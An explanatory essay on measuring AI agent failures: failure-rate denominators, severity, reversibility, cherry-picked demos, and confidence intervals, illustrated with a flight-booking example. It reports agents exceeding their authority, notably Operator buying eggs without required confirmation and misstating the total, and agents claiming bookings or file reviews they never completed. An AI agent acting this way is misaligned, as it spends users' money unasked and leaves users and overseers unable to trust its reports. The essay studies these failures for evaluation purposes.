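# Error rates and reversibility of AI agent actions: evaluating agents by their failures

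## What an AI agent does and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change things outside the conversation. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but when it is connected to tools that search and pay for flights, its output can lead to a charge on someone's credit card. Agents now book travel, shop, send email, and edit and delete files for their users. Sellers usually introduce them with a successful run. Finding out how an agent behaves when things go badly is harder, because it requires a definition of failure, a count of the occasions on which the agent could have failed, and some idea of how much harm each failure does.

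Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd, a request that Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use to illustrate a typical agent task in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. People already use agents to book flights often enough to concern one airline. In November 2026 United banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and a possible conflict with federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

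### From the request to the ticket

The model uses the airline's website only through the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, permissions and limits (some researchers call it a scaffold). The harness sends the model the traveller's request and a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and gives its inputs, such as the flight search with Seattle, Boston and 3 June. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. This loop continues through the passenger form and the payment page until the model writes a final message without a tool call or the harness stops it at a limit.

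Some agents have no dedicated flight tool and work from screenshots, so each call is a click or a few keystrokes. Rosset and colleagues say such tasks can take anywhere from a handful of steps to hundreds.

A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and recommends several per task because a model's output varies between attempts. Anthropic also points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in two sorts of harness, one built for a specific benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and one for general use. The purpose-built harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers,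 and in 11 of 12 on one about fixing software. A failure rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and it may not hold when a company puts the same model into a different product.

Suppose the software misreads the travel date. If a chatbot recommends a flight on the wrong day, the traveller may notice and ask again, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent that makes the same mistake buys the wrong ticket, and how much of her money the traveller gets back depends on the fare rules. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational. It adds that an agent's errors build on each other. If the agent assumes early on that the saved passenger profile is the right one, it carries that assumption through every later page, and it usually leaves no record that it was unsure.

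*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator made a $31.43 purchase from the grocery service Instacart without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required. A chatbot that misunderstood him in the same way would have given him a link instead of making a purchase.

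### Five ways the booking can end

1. The agent books correctly. The traveller holds one ticket for 3 June at the cheapest fare, and the final message describes it accurately.
2. The agent does not complete the booking. It finds no seats or cannot get past a login page, and it tells her so.
3. The agent completes the booking wrongly. She has a ticket, but for 4 June.
4. The agent completes the booking with an unwanted side effect. She has the right ticket and also a second one, or the agent has typed her passport number into a page that had no need of it.
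5. The agent reports a booking that does not exist.

Every item after the first is a failure, meaning a run that leaves the world, or the user's understanding of it, different from what she asked for. A run is judged by the state of the world, never by the agent's final message. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

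Wrong bookings often start with a vague request. "Next Friday" can mean two dates, so it is safer to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, 45 of which were deliberately ambiguous. The models had explicit instructions to ask when a request was unclear, but in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks they changed something anyway.

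A side effect is a change or disclosure beyond what the user authorised. To identify unauthorised changes, the same study lists every change the agent made during the run, then removes those the user authorised and a few bits of routine bookkeeping. Any change that remains is a side effect, as the second ticket would be. It could come from a retry, where the confirmation page is slow to load and the agent submits the payment again. Agents often resubmit. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent working from a command line sent two or more changes to the same address on 61.8% of its tasks. The platform refused 31% of its attempts, so many of those repeats did no harm, but a payment page may accept the second submission.

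The leaked passport number is harder to catch because a disclosure may not change any record the tester checks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore scores usefulness and leaks separately. In one of its scenarios, the agent's output lists errands, including a question for the dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. The same list without the biopsy gets full marks for usefulness and no leak.

An agent may report a booking that does not exist. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and describes an airline agent that announces an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database has no record of either. Such a report can leave a traveller at the airport without a ticket, even if the agent did not lie. One test environment in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) displays a forged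 "Saved" notice for a change that never reached the server, and an agent that believes the notice will repeat the error in good faith.

These categories overlap somewhat. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on old Windows programs of the kind that dental practices and accounting departments still use. One agent added a new patient and reported success, but although the record looked plausible, the insurance number was wrong. That run is both a wrong completion and a false report. An agent can also give up on a task and leave half-finished changes behind, which in the flight example might be a charge without a ticket. Anyone who counts failures has to decide in advance how to classify such runs.

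A failure is not always the agent's fault. If a flight has sold out, no agent could have booked it. Rosset and colleagues therefore give each run two scores, one for how well the agent worked given its circumstances and another for whether a reasonable user would consider the job done. An agent that stops at a sold-out flight can do well on the first and fail the second. Sometimes the written criterion is wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the grader marked it as a failure.

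### What a single success score merges

Suppose two agents each book the correct flight in 90 runs out of 100. In the other ten runs, the first agent tells the traveller that it could not find a suitable flight. The second buys a ticket for the wrong day in four runs, pays twice in three, and reports a booking it never made in three. Anyone would prefer the first agent, but both score 90% because the score counts all four kinds of failure the same way.

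Kapoor and colleagues complain that benchmarks for web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. In the logs of their own tests, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think such scoring also encourages agents to guess when they should stop and ask, because asking scores no better than a wrong guess, and a guess might be right.

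The results from *LegacyWorld* show how much the bin can hide. With instructions written by experts, GPT-5.4 completed only 3.6% of the 28 tasks, and in all the other runs it left the records as it had found them. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.9% correctly and left invalid results or unwanted changes in 35.7%. A success score puts Kimi far ahead. A dental practice might well prefer the agent that does almost nothing, or more likely neither. (Each model had one run per task, so these are rough profiles and no basis for a ranking.)

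The discussion so far assumes that the grader recognises a failure, but it may not. A grader that only checks for a ticket on 3 June will record the run with two tickets as a success. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also contained an unauthorised change, or 4.1% when ambiguous tasks are excluded. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in nearly the same share of runs (87.6% and 88.1%), but their rates of unauthorised changes were 23.9% and 7.5%. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a broader test that includes breaches of company policy and unfaithful statements to the customer. It found violations in between 27% and 78% of the successes on a customer-service benchmark.

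Better grading is possible. The browser study with the forged notice lists, for each task, the changes the agent must make and the things it must leave alone, and a run passes only if it satisfies both lists. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of consumer tasks, gives its grader a record of what changed in the test environment and credits only actions the agent actually completed. It also breaks failures down by type. With GPT-6 Astra, a larger share of failures came from required actions that the agent did not complete and from admissions that it could not find or verify something, a shift the overall score does not show. In the flight example, that would be a move towards the second outcome, which is probably the one a traveller minds least.

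### How often, and out of what

A failure can be judged by how often it happens, how severe it is, and whether anyone can undo it. Roughly, a failure is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state. Reversibility should be considered separately because the same mistake can have different consequences. The ticket booked for the wrong day costs little if the fare is refundable, but the full price if it is nonrefundable.

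A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, but people who quote failure rates often leave out the denominator. An agent that fails "1 percent of the time" might fail on 1% of its steps, in 1% of its runs or for 1% of its users, and these rates can describe very different levels of reliability. Suppose that each run is a booking that takes 30 steps, that each user starts 50 runs a year, that failures are independent and that one failed step ruins the run. If 1% of steps fail, the chance that a run contains at least one failed step is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The same method converts between per-run and per-user rates.

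| The claim | Failed steps | Failed runs | Users who meet a failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1% of steps" | 1% | 26% | nearly all |
| "1% of runs" | 0.03% | 1% | 39% |
| "1% of users" | 0.0007% | 0.02% | 1% |

The failure rate per run differs by a factor of about 1,300 between the top and bottom rows. Real agents do not follow this arithmetic exactly, because they can recover from errors. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents almost always had at least one failed tool call in a run, even when they solved the task. An agent can therefore have a high failure rate per step but a tolerable one per run, so converting between the two rates requires looking at the runs.

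The same failures can give different error rates, all of them correct, depending on which runs are counted in the denominator. Advani examined 1,797 runs of airline customer-service tasks, of which 393 failed. The agent claimed success in 45% of those failures, or about 10% of all runs. A traveller who has been told that her flight is booked needs to know how often such claims are false. That rate is about 11%, assuming the agent also claimed success in every run that succeeded. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agents did not open them all. Their headline figure is that agents misled the user about this in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, which is 55% of all reviews.

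### How bad

Severity is how much harm a failure does, judged separately from how often it happens. The separation comes from safety engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and nuclear plants. As Rabanser and colleagues explain, engineers in these fields assess the probability of a failure and its consequence separately, and they may reject a part that fails rarely but disastrously in favour of one that fails more often and harmlessly. The classical formula then multiplies the two:

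risk = probability of a failure × average severity when one occurs

Suppose one agent picks the wrong seat in one run out of ten, and changing it costs $10. Another buys a non-refundable $1,000 ticket for the wrong day once in a thousand runs. The expected loss is $1 per run for both. An airline with millions of bookings might treat the two agents as equal, but a traveller who books twice a year and cannot spare $1,000 should not, and she can't tell them apart from the expected loss alone. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% does not get a high mark.

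Most counts of agent failures do not measure how much harm each failure caused. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a change was unauthorised and whether anyone outside the organisation could see it, but not how much harm it caused, so a stray comment on an internal ticket and a duplicate internal meeting each count once. Aviation has a more demanding target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which specifies both the severity of the failure and the denominator for the rate.

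## What a demonstration proves and what it leaves out

Most people first see an AI agent in a recorded or live demonstration, where someone gives it a task and it succeeds. The audience does not learn how many other runs there were or how they ended, so it cannot calculate the agent's success rate.

Suppose a company wants to film its agent booking the flight from Seattle to Boston. The presenter chooses a date with plenty of seats and an airline whose website the agent handles well, which rules out United because it bans agents. Before filming, she logs in to the site and saves a credit card so that the agent doesn't have to log in. She then records until a take goes well, publishes that take and deletes the rest. The video is genuine and proves that the agent can book a flight under at least one set of conditions, but it gives a traveller very little idea of how often the agent would succeed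 in booking her flight.

OpenAI made several of these choices when it launched Operator in January 2025, and its staff mentioned them openly. GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025) transcribes the live stream, in which Yash Kumar of OpenAI asks the agent to book a restaurant table through OpenTable, one of the companies OpenAI had worked with to make sure Operator performed well on their sites. Kumar had already given the agent a standing instruction that he lived in San Francisco, and it used this when OpenTable assumed he was in Virginia. He had also logged in to the grocery service Instacart before the show for a later task. Because the broadcast was live, he could not choose the take, and there were hitches. The table he accepted was gone before the agent could reserve it. "That's never happened before," he said, so there had been earlier runs, though he did not say how many.

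### The arithmetic of the best take

Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs and that the runs are independent. A presenter who records n takes gets at least one good one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and one that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore 1/0.97, or about 1.03. A viewer who first thought the two agents equally likely should move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the better one after watching a video of a success from those ten takes. If she instead sees the agent succeed in a single live attempt, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 and she should move to 75%.

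| Takes the presenter can choose from | Chance of a good take, 30% agent | Chance of a good take, 90% agent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 83% | nearly 100% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | nearly 100% | 1.03 |

A demonstration that shows only the best take corresponds to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe pass@k as a measure of best-case capability.

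A product on sale can realistically have a success rate of 30% on a task. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the research page that accompanied Operator, lists the number of successes in ten attempts at each of eight prompts. Operator built a shopping list in the task manager Todoist ten times out of ten, but found a suitable Seattle townhouse on the property site Redfin three times out of ten. It succeeded at least three times on every prompt, so OpenAI could have filmed a good run of each, and viewers could not have told from those eight videos that the townhouse search usually failed.

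The wording of the request also matters. Operator found a London concert hall on a venue-hire site in eight out of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, but in only three out of ten without those hints. A presenter who has used the agent for months will write the more detailed prompt out of habit, while a new customer probably won't.

Choosing which task to show can have the same effect as choosing which take to show. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the others. Repeating a failed task would be useless, but a presenter who tries ten different tasks has a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. Even an unselected run takes place in conditions the tester arranged. In *New Paper*, a summary of their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare running a benchmark once to stress-testing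 a car once in perfect weather.

### Devin's launch and two independent trials

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent that writes software. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented a series of clips, each showing one success. Devin built and published an interactive website, fixed a bug in an algebra library, and completed what Wu called a real job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The post also reported a success rate of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The algebra fix was one of the benchmark's tasks.

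In Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, or about 14%. The best earlier system had resolved 4.8%, even when told which files to edit. Devin still failed on about six in seven issues, a rate that viewers could not have worked out from the demonstration clips.

The Upwork clip drew the most criticism. 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Devansh, a machine-learning engineer, noticed "road damage" in Upwork's search box and inferred that Cognition had looked for a job that suited Devin. He also found that a bug Devin fixed on screen was in a file Devin had created. 80 Level fairly adds that promotional material often uses hand-picked examples.

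Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024, and independent users could then count its successes and failures. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe 20 tasks that their company, Answer.AI, gave the agent. It succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. Devin succeeded at the first two tasks, which were moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet and building a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn. A report on those two tasks alone would have shown no failures.

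The next 18 tasks produced one more success, a set of research notes with sample code that was not fully correct. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would have been under 2%, so the early tasks were probably easier. People may well try a new tool first on tasks they expect it to complete, and if so, even an honest tester selects easier tasks unintentionally. The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

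One of the failures would have looked fine in a video. The team asked for a colour theme for a web page, and Devin delivered a page that appeared to work but was only showing the default colours. The problem became clear only when somebody tried to change the theme and nothing happened. Other failures would have been tedious to watch. In one, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support.

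*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a similar trial at the company Liquid AI, with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. Together the two trials had 4 full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. This is close to the benchmark figure of 13.86%, partly by luck, since the tasks were different and the samples small. Still, a prospective subscriber would have learned more from the benchmark figure than from all the clips.

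These results are now out of date. Four months after the Liquid AI trial, the same engineer wrote in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that Devin was like having three to five interns per engineer and was worth $500 a month, although it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. By November 2025, according to Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes) were merged into the customer's code, compared with 34% a year earlier. Cognition counted pull requests, whereas the independent trials counted tasks, so its figure may leave out tasks that Devin abandoned before proposing any code. Customers had probably also learned which tasks to give it. Cognition says that Devin does best when the requirements are clear from the start and worse when they change midway.

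### Operator and the eggs

In the Operator launch stream, Kumar also gave the agent a picture of a shopping list and asked it to buy the groceries on Instacart. The agent filled the basket, and he changed the number of eggs by hand, told it to place the order, and then skipped the payment. Later he had it find basketball tickets, but he logged in to the ticket site and clicked through the purchase himself. These were sensible choices for a live broadcast, but they meant that the audience did not see how the agent behaved at checkout in either case.

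A few weeks later, Operator spent $31.43 on eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without being asked to buy them. Fowler describes the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He had given Operator his logins for grocery services, not thinking that this also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone notified him of the purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and four fees made up the rest of the $31.43, but Operator reported the total as $19.68.

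OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company had already published figures that made such a mistake unsurprising. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), released on the day of the launch, reports that testers gave a version without safeguards 100 typical prompts and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 5 of them potentially severe or hard to reverse. With safeguards, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, so it missed about one in twelve. The presenters had also warned viewers that it would make mistakes, and Kumar told AARP that "it also fails miserably at a lot of things". OpenAI was fairly candid about the failure rate, but viewers could not learn it from the demonstration.

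Fowler's story is a selected run too. Over a week he used Operator to book a restaurant, make a meme and change a Facebook privacy setting. It got a date wrong on a calendar and failed to negotiate with a customer service agent. He does not say how many attempts he made, and the headline was about the eggs. A reporter who tries ten tasks with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of having at least one failure to write about. The egg purchase proves that Operator could spend money without asking, but a single purchase cannot show how often it did so.

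Operator is no longer a separate product. OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT in July 2025, according to an update to the company's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

### Demonstrations in 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since then, but reporters who try them on ordinary errands still run into problems that launch material leaves out. Google's *The new era of browsing* invites users of its Chrome browser to hand "complex travel logistics" to an agent called auto browse. *We let Chrome's Auto Browse agent surf the web for us* (Whitwam, 2026) tested it on common web tasks and concluded that agents were still unpolished and that giving them anything important was not a great idea. In October, *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel* (Wright, 2026) reported that Meta's agent Muse still got stuck on some basic tasks. These are small tests by individual reporters and, like Fowler's, cannot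 establish an error rate.

Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (July 2026) tested the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps inside ChatGPT. Even with the apps connected, ChatGPT at first said it could not use them, and each worked only after further prompting. A video that started at the last prompt would show all three apps working and hide the earlier failures. Anthropic's Claude had much less trouble with its equivalent apps.

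The most widely seen case of the year came in January, when the coding company Cursor announced that a large group of agents had built a web browser. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", in a post that had over 6 million views. Two days after Cursor's own article, embedding-shapes (2026) objected in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the company had not backed up the impression of success it gave.

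### When the best run is the right one to show

Cursor's defenders can reply that the project wasn't meant to show reliability. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes it as an experiment in how far a large fleet of agents could go. He had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he was very surprised to see one of roughly the quality he had in mind so soon. The best run is the right evidence for a forecaster, or for someone assessing whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, because both want to know what a system could do. One unexpected success is strong evidence of that, and nine failed attempts before it would hardly weaken it.

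An agent's best run can be a fair guide to what a customer will get when failed runs do no harm and the customer can recognise a good one. A programmer who can run an agent ten times, test each result and throw away nine can choose the best run, just as the presenter did. But if a traveller's agent buys a ticket for the wrong day on its first run, she can't simply discard that run and try again.

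### What a presenter could disclose

A presenter who records ten takes of an agent and publishes only one leaves out nearly all the evidence she has about it. Nine successes in ten are about 2,800 times more probable from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time than from one that succeeds 30% of the time. If she shows one of the nine successes without mentioning the count, that ratio falls to 1.03. Even a short remark about the takes helps. If she says that she stopped at the first success, on the fourth take, that result is 114 times more probable from the 30% agent.

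The count is informative only if viewers know how the presenter chose the task. Cognition drew its 570 issues at random, which is the cleanest method. A presenter with a single task could say whether she picked it before or after seeing the agent attempt it, and whether she had tuned the site, the account or the wording. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives this kind of detail for Operator's benchmark scores, including that the test computer's dock, the bar of program icons, was on the right side of the screen because this improved performance.

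She should also list what people did during the run, such as logging in, correcting a quantity, typing a card number or repeating a prompt. Cognition's benchmark report states that Devin received no user input after the initial instruction and had 45 minutes per issue.

Companies have the least incentive to show failed runs, but customers need to see them to judge how bad a mistake might be. Cognition explained two of Devin's failures in detail and published the agent's code edits for others to inspect. For the flight video, a caption like this would be enough: "We recorded ten takes on a route we chose in advance. A member of staff logged in and entered the card details. The agent booked the correct flight seven times, stopped without booking twice, and once bought a ticket for the wrong date, 4 June."

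## How many runs it takes to estimate a failure rate

Suppose a company publishes all ten takes of its agent booking a flight, and the agent gets the date wrong in one. The observed failure rate is 10%, but agents with very different underlying rates could produce that result. An agent that books the wrong date in one of 40 runs on average has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in ten, while one that does it in a third of its runs has a 10% chance of doing so no more than once. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of rates that could reasonably have produced the observed count. Its width depends on the number of runs, the number of failures and how much the runs have in common.

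### A clean record

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound, which solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

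When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent that completes 300 bookings without a failure may still fail once in 100 runs. Lowering this 1% upper bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard, SIL 4, that requires a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000. An agent would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that it met such a target. If one of the 300 runs does fail, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester needs about 470 runs in total, with no second failure,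 to bring it back to 1%.

Developers often report zero failures without giving the upper bound. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives several examples, including a study that found no cases of a model misgrading work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.11%, or about one run in 930.

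The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the tester believed before the runs. If she thought every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the two interpretations give nearly the same result, because her 95% upper bound after n runs without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

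### When some runs fail

The textbook confidence interval for a rate uses the normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for language-model benchmarks, whose scores companies usually published with no indication of uncertainty. If a fraction s of n runs fail, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

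Ten runs are not many. For one failure in ten, the formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%, and for no failures it gives 0% to 0%, as though the tester had proved the agent perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the normal approximation for this reason. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

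(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed fraction lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the observed fraction. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when no run fails. If an agent gets the date wrong in one of ten runs, the interval goes from 1.8% to 40%.

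The same calculation works for Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought the eggs. OpenAI's testers found five potentially severe errors in 100 typical prompts. If each came from a different prompt and the prompts were a fair sample, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, so the true rate could be anywhere from one prompt in 45 to one in nine. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which sums binomial probabilities instead of approximating them, is slightly wider at 1.6% to 11.3%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious for general use, but I see little harm in caution when the failure is severe.

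Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller less than the papers' titles suggest. For rare failures, though, even thousands of runs may be too few, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of failures as well as the number of runs. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of having no failures in 1,000 runs, and the normal interval then has zero width, as it does after ten runs without a failure.

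Comparing two agents takes even more runs. Suppose a company says its new version has cut wrong bookings from 1% to 0.5%. A tester would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Miller recommends giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them this way halves the variance of the difference.

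### Repeated runs and related tasks

The calculations so far treat every run as fresh evidence. Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 booking tasks and runs each one five times. She has 500 results, but if the agent cannot handle multi-city routes, all five runs of a multi-city task will probably fail, and the last four tell her very little about new tasks. The correlation r between runs of the same task measures this overlap. It is 1 if all the runs of a task end the same way, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks. With n runs in total and m runs per task, the effective sample size is

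n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The denominator, which survey statisticians call the design effect, comes from the variance of an average. If m results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, compared with σ²/m for independent results. With r = 0.8, the tester's 500 runs give an estimate as precise as 500/4.2, or about 119, independent runs would. Repeating the 100 tasks more times would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 100/0.8 = 125.

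Correlations this high do occur. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question and found values of r between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use. Over that range, five runs of 100 tasks give as much information as about 120 to 230 independent runs. An evaluator with 400 runs to allocate therefore gets a more precise estimate by spreading them over as many tasks as possible. The paper calculates that 100 tasks run four times give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks run 40 times, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. It also includes a standard-error formula that treats every run as independent, a mistake Miller warns against.

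Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how consistent an agent is on a given task. Pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is meant to measure this. Repeats also show where the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a company can hand failing tasks to people if the set is fixed and identifiable, but not if the failures are unpredictable.

Results on different tasks can be correlated too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied a set of school maths problems, many of which share a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems are about as informative as 13 independent ones. An ordinary 95% interval contained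 the true score only 51% of the time.

The software tasks in SWE-bench, which come from 12 code repositories, were much less alike. The correlation within a repository was about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 randomly chosen ones. A tester who runs 50 bookings on one airline's website cannot tell from that website alone whether they resemble variants of a template or bugs in a repository. Qiu proposes estimating r from earlier results. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten other systems predicted the spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

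If no run fails, there is no way to estimate r, the correlation between runs of the same task. The cautious choice is then to count tasks rather than runs. If 300 runs without a failure consist of 30 tasks run ten times each, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, compared with 1% for 300 different tasks.

### From step errors to failed runs

Because testing long tasks is expensive, evaluators can instead measure how often single steps fail and calculate the failure rate of the whole task, as with the 30-step booking earlier. On the same assumptions, an agent that fails on 1% of its steps completes a run of 70 steps with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. To complete 99% of such runs, the agent could fail on only about one step in 7,000.

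Real runs don't meet these assumptions, which can change the result a great deal. In every row below, the agent makes an error on 1% of its steps on average.

| What happens over 70 steps | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and any one ruins the run | 49% |
| The agent corrects 80% of its errors before they matter | 87% |
| Errors cluster: one run in ten is on a difficult website where 10% of steps fail, and the rest have no errors | 90% |
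| Only five of the 70 steps can ruin the booking | 95% |

The simple formula is too pessimistic in all three variations, though it can be less so when the decisive steps are also the hard ones. For example, if the five decisive steps each fail 5% of the time, 77% of runs succeed. The run failure rate therefore can't be estimated well from the step error rate alone.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole tasks. It uses results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance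 of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

Under this model, the longest task an agent can complete with probability q is ln q / ln 0.5 half-lives. That is about a third of a half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it should have had an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the noise. The fit was worse for humans, whose success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. That implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

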